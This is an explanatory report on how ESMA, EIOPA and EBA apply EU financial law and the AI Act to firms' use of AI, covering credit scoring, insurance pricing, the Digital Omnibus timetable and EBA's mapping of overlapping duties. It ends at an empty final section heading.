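# The European Supervisory Authorities on AI in Investment Services, Insurance and Banking

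## The three authorities, their Joint Committee and the EU AI Act

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are three EU bodies that promote consistent supervision of financial firms across the member states. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banking and payments, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurance and workplace pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers securities markets and investment services. Between May 2024 and December 2025, each published an account of how the law in its sector applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Financial firms that use AI need to know which rules apply to them, and groups that operate in more than one sector also need to know whether the three authorities interpret those rules in the same way.

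Two bodies of law govern the use of AI in EU finance. The first is financial services law, most of which predates the current wave of AI. MiFID II covers how investment firms are organised and how they treat clients, Solvency II covers insurers' capital and governance, the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) covers how insurance is sold, and the Capital Requirements Regulation and Directive (CRR and CRD) cover banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), on technology and cyber risk, applies to all three sectors. Firms must follow these rules whether a person, conventional software or an AI system does the work. The second is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI systems, which covers finance as well as areas such as recruitment, policing and medical devices.

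### What the authorities and the Joint Committee can decide

The EU set up the three authorities in 2010 through three closely matching regulations that largely share the same article numbers. EBA's is *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), on EUR-Lex. One aim in Article 1 is supervisory convergence, which means getting national supervisors to read and apply EU rules in the same way. Those national supervisors ("competent authorities" in EU texts), such as BaFin in Germany, still do the day-to-day work of licensing firms, inspecting them and punishing breaches. The European Central Bank (ECB) does much of this for the largest banks of the euro area, and ESMA directly supervises a few kinds of firm, including credit rating agencies. The heads of the national supervisors also hold the votes on each ESA's Board of Supervisors, so they help decide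 the views that the ESA then asks them to follow.

A single firm can come under more than one of the three authorities. EBA's remit covers banks, payment institutions, e-money institutions and investment firms. For investment firms, EBA deals with the rules on capital, while ESMA deals with the rules on how they treat their clients. A bank that sells funds to savers has to follow MiFID II for that business, so a chatbot on its website can fall within the remit of both EBA and ESMA.

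An ESA can override a national supervisor only at the end of a long procedure. If a supervisor appears to be in breach of EU law, EBA can investigate under Article 17 and, within two months, recommend a remedy. If the supervisor has not complied a month later, the European Commission may issue a formal opinion. EBA can give orders directly to a firm only if the supervisor ignores that opinion too, and only under rules that bind firms without national legislation. In certain cross-border disputes between supervisors, EBA first mediates and can then impose a binding settlement under Article 19. These powers cover the financial laws named in Article 1(2) and any other binding act that gives EBA tasks. The AI Act is not among the named laws. The ESAs can explain how it fits with the law of their sectors, but national authorities enforce it in finance.

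The Joint Committee handles matters that cross the sectors. EBA, in *ESAs' Joint Committee publishes Work Programme for 2026* (2025), described it as a forum in which the three authorities regularly and closely coordinate their supervisory activities. Its fields include risks to financial stability, consumer protection, cybersecurity and financial conglomerates (groups that combine, say, a bank and an insurer). Under Article 2(3) of the founding regulation, the ESAs use the committee to reach joint positions. Its one stronger power, under Article 20, is to settle disagreements between national supervisors from different sectors, through the same route of mediation and binding decision. A joint position, such as the July 2026 statement on frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models), has much less force, because the three authorities' agreement alone does not make it law.

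### The legal force of each instrument

An ESA comes closest to writing law when it drafts technical standards. The Commission adopts them, and they then bind firms and supervisors as EU regulations or decisions. An ESA can draft a standard only on points that financial legislation has delegated.

Guidelines are weaker, but they still involve a formal procedure, known as "comply or explain". Under Article 16, an ESA may address guidelines to all national supervisors or all firms in its field, and the addressees must "make every effort to comply". Within two months, each national supervisor must confirm that it complies or intends to comply, or explain why not. If a supervisor refuses, the ESA publishes that fact and may publish the reasons. A guideline can also require firms to report whether they comply.

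Opinions have no such procedure. Article 16a covers opinions to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, while opinions to national supervisors are based on Article 29, on a common supervisory culture. A supervisor that disagrees with an opinion addressed to it does not have to say so. Public statements, factsheets and letters are even less formal. They are not in the list of powers in Article 8(2), and they create no duty to comply or explain.

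None of the three authorities issued its main document on AI as guidelines. ESMA issued a public statement to firms in May 2024. EIOPA addressed an opinion to national supervisors in August 2025. EBA set out its comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law in a factsheet and a letter in November and December 2025. This may be partly because Article 16(2a) bars guidelines from merely referring to legislation or reproducing it. Much of the authorities' message to firms was that existing law already applied to AI, and guidelines are a poor format for that message alone.

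The choice of instrument affects an individual firm less than it affects consistency between countries. A supervisor that penalises an investment firm over a faulty AI adviser acts under the national law that implements MiFID II, which binds the firm with or without a statement from ESMA. The statement is evidence of how the supervisor is likely to read that law. When ESMA issues guidelines, the public can see which national supervisors have declined to follow the common reading. Supervisors do not have to declare whether they follow an opinion or a statement, so differences between countries may go unnoticed until a case reveals them.

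### The AI Act and its two financial high-risk uses

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties that matter most to finance but kept the basic design. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk: a short list of banned practices, high-risk uses with extensive duties, limited-risk uses, and everything else.

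*Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Banks and insurers have scored customers with statistical formulas for decades, and whether a given formula is an AI system depends on whether it infers in this sense.

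Duties under the Act depend on a firm's role. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting. Putting a system into service includes first use by the firm that made it, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys the same model from a software company is normally only the deployer. It can still become the provider by changing the purpose of a system it bought, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for judging loan applicants. The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

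Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses, and two of its entries are specific to finance. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. These entries do not cover scoring companies for loans or pricing motor or home insurance.

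The European Commission, in *Essential Services*, has published examples that show where it draws the line. A numerical score that supports a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage is high-risk. So is a score that a credit agency produces and passes to someone else, such as a landlord or a telecoms company, because the party that runs the system need not be the one that takes the decision. Several neighbouring tools fall outside:

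- monitoring borrowers for signs of default after the loan is granted, where the purpose is solely internal and prudential;
- valuing collateral, so long as the system looks only at the asset;
- helping applicants to fill in a form, or handling complaints about a decision;
- deciding on margin credit, which lets clients borrow against securities they already hold, and which the Commission regards as a non-essential service.

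In insurance, the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that reviews life insurance applications using mortality tables, and one that predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group and turns the figure into a premium. Systems that check health insurance claims are outside point 5(c), even though a refused claim may hurt the customer as much as a high premium. Systems used to design life insurance products are also outside it, provided that they do not assess or price individual customers.

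Neither entry mentions investment advice, portfolio management or trading. An investment firm is more likely to face the high-risk duties as an employer, because the Act's list also includes software that sorts job applications. MiFID II remains the main source of duties for the firm's dealings with clients. This difference alone would lead ESMA to write a different kind of document from EBA's or EIOPA's.

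Article 6(3) can exempt a system on the list from the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exception will rarely apply to credit scoring, because it excludes systems that profile people.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system. Deployers must monitor the system in use. Lenders and insurers that deploy systems under points 5(b) and 5(c) must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Since the Omnibus, they may reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

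### Existing governance rules and the financial supervisor's role

Financial firms already have to document their models and answer for their internal controls under sector law, and the legislators tried to avoid duplicating that work. A recital of the Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "limited derogations" for banks on quality management and monitoring, and extends the same regime to insurers, insurance intermediaries and other financial firms subject to internal governance requirements. *The EU AI Act and Respective Regulation of Financial Services*, by Squire Patton Boggs, explains that a firm may keep the AI Act's technical documentation and automatic logs within the records that financial law already requires. As a deployer, it can meet the monitoring duty by complying with its sector's rules on internal governance.

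This relief covers only particular duties, and the rest of the Act still applies. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties more broadly where other EU law gives equal or better protection, but only for systems connected with certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The credit and insurance uses do not qualify because they are listed in Annex III. Banks and insurers therefore have to work out the overlap between the Act and other EU law duty by duty, as EBA set out to do for its own sector.

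The Act also relies on existing institutions for enforcement. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, makes a firm's own financial supervisor the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act for a given kind of system) for high-risk systems used "in direct connection with the provision of" financial services (Article 74(6)). This covers a bank's credit-scoring model but presumably not its recruitment software, so the same bank may answer to a second authority for its hiring tools. Member states may also appoint a different authority for the financial uses, provided that they ensure coordination, so the arrangement can vary by country. National authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's common supervisory system should report to the ECB any findings relevant to its tasks.

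The role gives financial supervisors powers they may not have used before. They can demand full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets used to develop the system. They can also see the source code, but only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to judge conformity and other tests have proved insufficient.

The Omnibus did not change this arrangement, though it centralised enforcement in other areas. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive competence over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Parliament and Council made an exception for systems that financial institutions provide and that fall under Article 74(6). If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring system on it, the bank's financial supervisor would still supervise that system. If a technology company did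 the same and sold the system to the bank, the AI Office would supervise the company, and the national supervisor would supervise the bank's use of the system.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), on EUR-Lex, made the change. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old date. ESMA, EIOPA and EBA had already published their main documents by then, so any August 2026 date in those documents for these duties is out of date.

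A high-risk system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This could matter a good deal to lenders, since credit models tend to run for years with periodic recalibration. The amended Article 111(2) sets no threshold for when these adjustments add up to a significant design change, so lenders and supervisors will probably disagree about some cases.

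Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans and the duty on AI literacy have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus softened the literacy duty, so a firm must now take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. It left the general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, including for Article 74, which gives financial supervisors their enforcement role. They therefore received that role more than a year before the main duties they are to enforce take effect. Until December 2027, a bank's credit-scoring system or a health insurer's pricing model must comply with sector law and data protection law, but not yet with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

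## ESMA and EIOPA: what existing law already requires of firms that use AI

ESMA and EIOPA both hold that financial law already governs most of what firms do with AI. MiFID II obliges an investment firm to recommend products that suit the client, the IDD obliges anyone who sells insurance to act fairly, and the firm's board answers for compliance. These duties apply whatever tool the firm uses, because a client who buys an unsuitable fund loses the same money whether a person or a neural network picked it. A rule that named particular technologies would soon be out of date, and firms could escape it by relabelling their tools. When EIOPA (2025) announced its opinion on AI, it described the principles in insurance law as "broad, technologically neutral". On this view, supervisors do not need new rules, but they need an agreed account of what "suitable", "fair" or "adequate records" means when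 a model produces the decision.

EIOPA weighed the alternatives in its *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). If it did nothing, firms would have to guess what supervisors expected, and supervisors in different countries would expect different things. Late guidance would also force firms to rebuild controls they had already paid for. Detailed guidance on individual uses would give more certainty, but EIOPA would have to write it one use at a time. It chose general guidance, while acknowledging that some uses may need more detail and that a poorly controlled system could therefore still reach customers. Andres Lehtmets, commenting on EIOPA's work on the IDD, says the directive's neutrality once counted as a strength, but he now sees a regulatory gap that is becoming harder to ignore.

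### ESMA's statement on retail investment services

ESMA published its statement, *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 30 May 2024, two months before the AI Act entered into force. It is guidance for investment firms, and for banks that provide investment services, when they deal with retail clients. Its central point is that "firms' decisions remain the responsibility of management bodies", whether people or AI tools make them. Directors therefore need an appropriate understanding of how their firm uses AI and must set up ways to monitor the AI's performance.

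ESMA also expects the data used in an investment tool to be relevant, sufficient and representative, whether the firm collected it or bought it. Testing and monitoring should match the scale, complexity and risk of the system, so a tool that drafts marketing emails needs less of both than one that rebalances portfolios. Tools used in advice and portfolio management should also undergo periodic stress tests under extreme market conditions. A firm that buys a tool should follow MiFID II's rules on outsourcing critical or important functions, which require due diligence in choosing the supplier and adequate controls over it.

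A recommendation must fit the client's finances, objectives, tolerance for risk, and knowledge and experience, however the firm arrived at it. ESMA points firms to its existing guidelines on suitability, which cover automated advice and, unlike the statement, oblige national supervisors to comply or explain why they do not. ESMA also says firms should check the accuracy of the information an AI system uses before anything reaches a client. Afterwards, they should check any process that delivers information through AI "sufficiently" often, though ESMA does not define how often that is.

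Clients should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and whatever a firm tells them about its use of AI must be clear, fair and not misleading. The firm should record its data sources, algorithms and decision processes, any later modifications to them, and any complaints.

Paragraph 4 applies ESMA's expectations to staff use of public services such as ChatGPT, "with or without the direct knowledge and approval of senior management". Suppose an adviser at a bank pastes a client's income, savings and goals into a public chatbot, asks for a draft recommendation, tidies the wording and sends it to the client without any manager knowing. The advice is still the bank's, and the suitability duty applies in full. If the chatbot invented a fund's past return or understated its fees, the client has received misleading information, and the bank cannot pass responsibility to the chatbot's maker, with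 which it may not have a contract.

The bank has a problem even if the recommendation is sound. The client's personal data has gone to an outside company, the client does not know that AI was used, and nobody at the bank has tested the tool. The bank's file will show a recommendation by a human adviser, so a supervisor looking into a complaint could not reconstruct how the draft was produced.

ESMA asks for "appropriate measures" against such use and leaves the choice to the firm, which could block public tools or offer staff an approved one. A bank that did both and trained its advisers could presumably defend its organisational arrangements well, but it would still be responsible for any unsuitable advice. The law firm Linklaters notes that ESMA later asked firms in a survey whether they had blocked employees from using public generative AI tools (those that produce text, images or code).

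### AI use by securities firms and ESMA's follow-up

ESMA and several national supervisors ran that survey in the third quarter of 2025. More than 700 firms answered, and 45% of them had no AI in use or in development, according to ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). Adoption varied mostly with firm size. Among large firms, 96% used AI or planned to, while 65% of firms with ten staff or fewer did not use it. Firms described 836 uses, of which 87% were internal and 10% client-facing. They listed 86 chatbots but only two cases of robo-advice (automated investment advice). Generative AI accounted for 44% of the uses and agentic systems (language models that can act through other software) for 17%.

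These totals are only a rough guide. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses, while only ten came from Germany and five from Luxembourg, a major centre for investment funds. In France, 90% of respondents told the national supervisor, the AMF, that they used AI or soon would (Crowdfund Insider, *France*, 2026). ESMA's figures are also more than a year old. They show that 53% of investment managers and investment firms had no AI in use or in development. In November 2026, Knab's *EFAMA survey* reported that 64% of 125 European asset managers had AI in live use. The difference is probably due partly to growth in AI use and partly to which firms were surveyed.

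ESMA concluded in March 2026 that existing sector rules "seem fit for purpose", because most uses were internal and none appeared to be high-risk under the AI Act. This conclusion is reasonable for the uses that firms reported, but a survey of firms cannot count the tools that staff use in secret, which paragraph 4 covers.

On 26 February 2026, ESMA followed its statement with a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading, in which computer programs decide when and how to place orders. As Linklaters explains, neither MiFID II nor its technical standard on algorithmic trading specifically addresses AI, but ESMA wants firms to recognise AI's use and impact in such trading. The briefing also covers who is responsible for compliance when a firm uses someone else's algorithm. ESMA has also set up an expert group to help national supervisors learn how to supervise AI.

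### EIOPA's opinion: scope and proportionality

EIOPA issued its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* on 6 August 2025. It is addressed to national supervisors but concerns insurers and intermediaries such as brokers. The opinion covers only AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These include customer chatbots and systems used for motor and home insurance pricing, fraud detection and most claims handling. EIOPA acknowledges that Solvency II and the IDD also apply to high-risk systems, but it left those systems out to avoid overlapping instructions.

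EIOPA also adopted the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Insurers and actuaries dispute how that definition applies to generalised linear models (GLMs), long-used statistical formulas in which the weight of each input is visible. EIOPA holds that insurance law requires proportionate controls on any mathematical model, whether or not it counts as AI.

An insurer should begin by assessing the likely impact of each system. The impact on customers depends on factors such as how many people the system affects, whether they include vulnerable people, how sensitive the data is and how far the system acts alone. It also depends on whether the insurance is compulsory by law or needed to take part in ordinary economic life. The impact on the insurer depends on whether a failure would interrupt the business, weaken its finances, put it in breach of its legal obligations or damage its reputation.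 The insurer then chooses controls to match that impact. EIOPA's expectations for a tool with little impact, such as one that sorts internal documents, are "very limited".

The controls fall into six areas, and EIOPA opens its discussion of each with the existing law behind it:

- **Fairness.** Insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove bias from data, monitor outcomes and give customers a way to seek redress. Ordinary complaints procedures will normally do.
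- **Data.** Training and test data should be complete, accurate and appropriate, including data from third parties, and insurers should document its limitations.
- **Records.** Insurers should keep enough information about data and modelling methods for someone to reproduce and trace the results.
- **Explainability.** Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a full account of how a system works. Customers who ask should get a plain account of how it influenced a decision that materially affects them.
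- **Human oversight.** The board is responsible for the overall use of AI, and the compliance, audit, data protection and actuarial functions each have their own checks. An AI officer or committee is optional.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** Insurers should watch for declining performance, protect systems against manipulation and have a fallback plan.

Insurers can partly make up for weakness in one area with stronger measures in another. For example, if an insurer has no suitable alternative to a text or image processing system whose outputs nobody can fully explain, EIOPA accepts stronger data governance or human oversight as compensation. Insurers also remain responsible for systems they buy. If a supplier's intellectual property rights prevent them from seeing how a system works, they should protect themselves through contract terms, external audits or their own testing.

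### One pricing model in motor and life insurance

A gradient-boosted model makes predictions by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It can pick up combinations of factors that a simple formula misses, but it has no single list of weights that shows the reason for a premium.

The opinion applies if an insurer uses such a model to price private motor insurance. The impact is likely to be high, because the model sets a price for every customer and the law requires drivers to hold liability cover. The insurer has to look for proxy discrimination, in which a model infers a characteristic it may not use, such as ethnicity, from one that seems legitimate, such as location. EIOPA repeats two examples from European Commission guidelines on sex discrimination. An insurer may charge more for a larger engine, even though men tend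 to drive more powerful cars, but it may not set motor premiums by the driver's height or weight. With a boosted model, deleting one suspect column may not be enough, because the trees can reconstruct the same information from several harmless ones. The insurer therefore needs to examine the premiums as well as the inputs.

The insurer could explain a premium using SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, provided that it documents the technique's limits. It could also keep a traditional model for setting prices and use the boosted model only to challenge and refine it. Annex I to the opinion gives examples of records for higher-risk uses, including the reasons for choosing the algorithm. For high-impact systems, the examples also include the training data, the model's settings and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers needed to repeat a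 training run exactly. An insurer that finds this too burdensome may use other measures that keep the model auditable.

The opinion does not apply if the same insurer trains the same kind of model on mortality data to price individual life insurance. The AI Act classes that use as high-risk, but its requirements on data, documentation and oversight apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the life model is subject only to the general provisions of insurance and data protection law, even though legislators considered it more dangerous than the motor model, for which the opinion sets out detailed supervisory expectations.

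When EIOPA published the opinion, this gap was due to close within a year, but the Digital Omnibus prolonged it. In the meantime, a national supervisor could reasonably apply EIOPA's reading to life models, since the Solvency II and IDD articles that the opinion interprets also cover those models, but EIOPA has not asked supervisors to do this.

### The dispute over "no new requirements"

EIOPA states that its opinion sets no new requirements. It had said the same of the February 2025 draft, *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), but the industry did not accept this. Insurance Europe, which represents the national insurance associations, argued in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) that EIOPA used "should" so often that supervisors might treat its expectations as obligations. It wanted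 EIOPA to remove anything that Solvency II, the IDD or the other cited laws did not explicitly cover, or label it as only a suggestion. The federation also considered data "free of bias" an unrealistic standard, because some bias appears only once a model is running, and pointed out that an insurer that buys a system often cannot obtain the training data.

EIOPA changed a good deal of the text in response to the consultation:

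| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Opinion, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in data | Data is "free of bias" | Insurers make "reasonable efforts" to remove bias |
| Records in Annex I | Records that insurers "should" keep for "high-risk" uses | Examples that they "could" keep for "higher risk" uses |
| Audits of outcomes | Regular | "Where appropriate" |
| Impact criteria in the main text | No mention of customer numbers or purely internal use | Both included |
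| Systems from suppliers | Same accountability as for in-house systems | Adds contract terms, audits and testing where suppliers' rights limit access |
| Fairness metrics | A list of examples | The same list, with a warning about conflicts with actuarial fairness |

EIOPA kept the word "should". According to the law firm DLA Piper, in *AI and insurance* (2025), EIOPA replied in its feedback statement that the term is usual in its guidance and does not imply a binding obligation.

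EIOPA is formally right, because a supervisor can penalise an insurer only for breaching the underlying law. Insurance Europe is more accurate about the practical effect. Article 82 of Solvency II requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating technical provisions, the reserves that an insurer holds against future claims. EIOPA applies the same three criteria to the training data of any AI system within the opinion's scope, including fraud detection systems, which have nothing to do with reserves. The other provisions EIOPA cites on data concern underwriting, reserving and product testing. An insurer that had read those provisions narrowly would have more to do after August 2025 than before.

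EIOPA expected firms to face some additional costs. According to DLA Piper, EIOPA also told respondents that principles such as fairness and human oversight should guide even operators outside the scope of the laws it cites. This seems to go beyond interpreting those laws.

### Fairness metrics and equal premiums for equal risk

Some of the statistical tests of fairness listed in Annex I conflict with the principle of "equal risk, equal premium". The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), written by a working group, raises this difficulty and welcomes EIOPA's acknowledgement of it.

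One of the tests, demographic parity, requires a favourable outcome to be equally common in each group. Suppose low-mileage drivers cost an insurer €200 a year in claims and high-mileage drivers cost €400, and that 70% of men but only 30% of women have high mileage. An insurer that prices only on mileage charges equal premiums for equal risk, but its model fails demographic parity because 70% of women and only 30% of men get the low premium. To pass, the insurer would have to stop using mileage or charge men and women with the same mileage different prices, and EU equality law forbids the second option.

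Another test on the list, individual fairness, requires only that people with the same risk profile pay the same premium, and the mileage model passes it. EIOPA lets insurers choose the metrics that best suit their business and uses of AI, and the Actuarial Association of Europe's working group considers it realistic to let them document the trade-offs. This flexibility reduces consistency, because two insurers could run the same model, report different metrics and both claim to meet the opinion, and their national supervisors would have no common basis for disputing either claim.

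### Insurers' use of generative AI

When EIOPA drafted the opinion, pricing models were the familiar case, but generative AI was already spreading quickly. Its survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries closed on 15 July 2025, three weeks before EIOPA published the opinion. EIOPA (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of the insurers already used generative AI, and a further 23% planned to adopt it within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). About 64% of the uses were back-office tasks, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or drafting emails, and 36% were customer-facing. Most projects were still trials, and Lehtmets notes that three-quarters of the customer-facing uses were at the proof-of-concept stage.

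Insurers named hallucinations (false but plausible output) as the main risk, ahead of cybersecurity and data protection, and they depended heavily on outside suppliers. The opinion's main tools work least well in these conditions, because the insurer can neither inspect the training data nor fully explain the output, and has to rely on testing, contract terms and human checks. About half of the insurers (49%) had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. The rest may still have met EIOPA's expectations, because EIOPA lets insurers build AI into their existing risk management as long as they document how they do it.

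EIOPA will look at how national supervisors apply the opinion two years after its publication, in August 2027.

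## EBA: comparing the AI Act with banking and payments law

From December 2027, a bank that uses AI to score people who apply for loans will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as banking rules that already cover many of the same matters. EBA therefore had to consider whether a bank that complies with banking law must do the same work again for the AI Act, a question ESMA and EIOPA could mostly leave aside. EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI by September 2025 and the other 8% were testing or discussing it, though those figures cover every use of AI, not just credit scoring.

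In January 2025, EBA started a workstream to compare the AI Act's high-risk requirements with CRR and CRD, DORA, consumer and mortgage credit law, payments law and its own guidelines. It looked only at systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so the results do not cover a bank's recruitment software.

EBA set out the results in a short public factsheet and a letter, both dated 21 November 2025. The letter was addressed to John Berrigan and Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's departments for financial services and for digital policy. EBA did not publish it until 17 December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). The letter's annex contains the detailed comparison, which EBA hoped would help the Commission write guidelines on how the Act fits with financial law, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter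 on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025).

### Similarity of content and legal relief

In the factsheet, EBA graded each AI Act duty by how closely sector law resembles it:

- **Fully aligned:** the two duties are identical in substance.
- **Partially aligned:** they overlap, but each also asks for something the other does not.
- **Complementary:** they cover different matters and support each other.
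- **Not present:** sector law has no comparable provision.

Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025) reports that the EBA gave its top grade to only one comparison, on the right to an explanation. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a loan applicant whom a lender assesses by automated means can ask for a clear explanation, put their own case and have a person review the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by high-risk systems, but only where EU law does not already provide one. The EBA graded most of the other comparisons as partially aligned or complementary, and in about a third it found no comparable provision. For example, banking law has no obvious equivalent of the Act's duty to register a high-risk system in an EU database.

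In the letter, EBA sorted the AI Act's duties by how the Act treats their overlap with sector rules. For some duties, the Act lets compliance with sector rules count, wholly or partly, as compliance with the Act. For others, it lets firms integrate the new duty into their existing processes or combine it with them. EBA calls both kinds of relief regulatory synergies. The Act provides neither for the remaining duties, even though sector rules cover the same subjects.

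A bank may therefore get no relief from a duty under the Act, even when that duty closely resembles one in banking law. The table shows the main duties of a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model. It uses the Act's article numbers because some of those in the annex to EBA's letter are wrong. For example, the annex places data governance under Article 13 instead of Article 10.

| Duty | AI Act | Effect of sector rules | Related sector rules |
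|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Article 17 | Replace most of the duty | CRD |
| Monitoring the system in use | Article 26(5) | Replace the duty | CRD |
| Reporting serious incidents | Article 73 | Can replace part of the duty | DORA |
| Risk management | Article 9 | Bank may combine the two | CRD |
| Keeping documentation and logs | Articles 18, 19 and 26(6) | Bank may use its existing records | CRR, payments law |
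| Data governance | Article 10 | No relief | CRR, EBA guidelines |
| Human oversight | Articles 14 and 26(2) | No relief | CRR, consumer credit law |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | No relief | DORA |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Article 27 | No relief | One article on non-discrimination |

### A bank's own credit-scoring model

A bank might train a model to score applicants for consumer loans from their income, debts and payment history. The bank would then be both the provider and the deployer of the model, so it would have the duties of both.

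As provider, the bank needs a quality management system that includes written policies for designing, testing and changing the model, and a clear allocation of responsibility for it. CRD already requires banks to have clear lines of responsibility, internal controls and effective processes for managing risk. Under Article 17(4), a bank that complies with those governance rules also meets the AI Act's duty, except that it must still set up the Act's risk management system, a plan for monitoring the model after launch, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. The relief the bank gets on its monitoring duty as deployer has no such exceptions.

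The AI Act's relief on incident reporting is of limited use to banks that provide credit-scoring models. Under the Act, a provider already subject to equivalent reporting rules has to notify only serious incidents that breach EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. DORA requires banks to report major technology incidents. If that counts as equivalent, a bank no longer has to report the Act's other types of serious incident, such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but a credit-scoring model is unlikely to cause any of these. It could well turn down applicants because of their ethnic origin, and the bank would still have to report that under the Act, even if there was no technical fault.

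Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets a bank combine its risk management duties under the Act and banking law in a single process, with one committee and one register of risks, but that process must still meet every requirement of Article 9. A bank's credit risk team mainly checks whether the model approves borrowers who will default. Article 9 also requires the bank to consider risks to applicants' fundamental rights. If the model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one minority, the bank loses a little business and its capital is safe, so a process designed only to protect the bank could rate the problem as minor, even though it is a central concern under the AI Act.

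The bank may also file the model's documentation and logs with its existing records, but their content must still meet the AI Act's requirements. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that EBA saw the Act's duties to monitor, log and report as complementing existing duties on risk management under CRD, record-keeping under CRR and payments law, and incident reporting under DORA.

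### Duties without a regulatory synergy

Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which banking law closely matches the AI Act but gives banks no formal relief from it. DORA requires a bank to identify its technology risks, protect its systems, detect attacks, test its defences and plan how to recover. According to A&O Shearman, EBA considers that DORA extensively covers the AI Act's requirements on cybersecurity and business continuity. However, no clause in the Act treats a bank's compliance with DORA as compliance with Article 15.

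Banks also have some new work to do, because Article 15 lists attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data (data poisoning) and inputs designed to make a model err. A fraudster might, for example, discover which pattern of account transfers raises a score and then imitate it. DORA is broad enough to cover such attacks but doesn't mention them, and a bank whose security tests concentrate on network intrusions could miss them. The bank can reuse most of its DORA controls and evidence, but it should check them against the list in Article 15.

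The data governance requirements in CRR and the AI Act differ more than their similar wording suggests. CRR requires a bank that uses its own models to calculate capital to build them on accurate, complete and appropriate data that represents its actual borrowers. Article 10 of the AI Act requires data suited to the people on whom the bank intends to use the system, in this case loan applicants. Applicants include people the bank rejects, and it never learns whether they would have repaid. A model trained only on past borrowers could therefore meet the CRR test and still be unreliable for groups that the bank used to turn away. Article 10 also requires the bank to look for biases likely to affect fundamental rights. EBA's 2020 guidelines on granting loans come closer to this, since they say lenders should detect and prevent bias in automated credit decisions, but following guidelines cannot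 discharge a duty under the Act.

Consumer credit law lets an applicant ask for a person to step in after an automated assessment. The AI Act's human oversight rules require the bank to design the model so that staff can understand its limits, override a score and stop the system. The bank must also assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A bank whose staff get involved only after a complaint could therefore comply with consumer credit law but breach the AI Act.

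The weakest match is for the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27. Before first using the model, the bank must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups the model is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. EBA's annex matches this duty to a single article, on non-discrimination. That article forbids a discriminatory result, so a bank with a perfectly fair model could comply with it and still break Article 27 by not completing the written assessment in advance. The bank's data protection impact assessment would be more helpful in meeting this duty, but EBA's comparison did not cover data protection law.

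### EBA's findings and their limits

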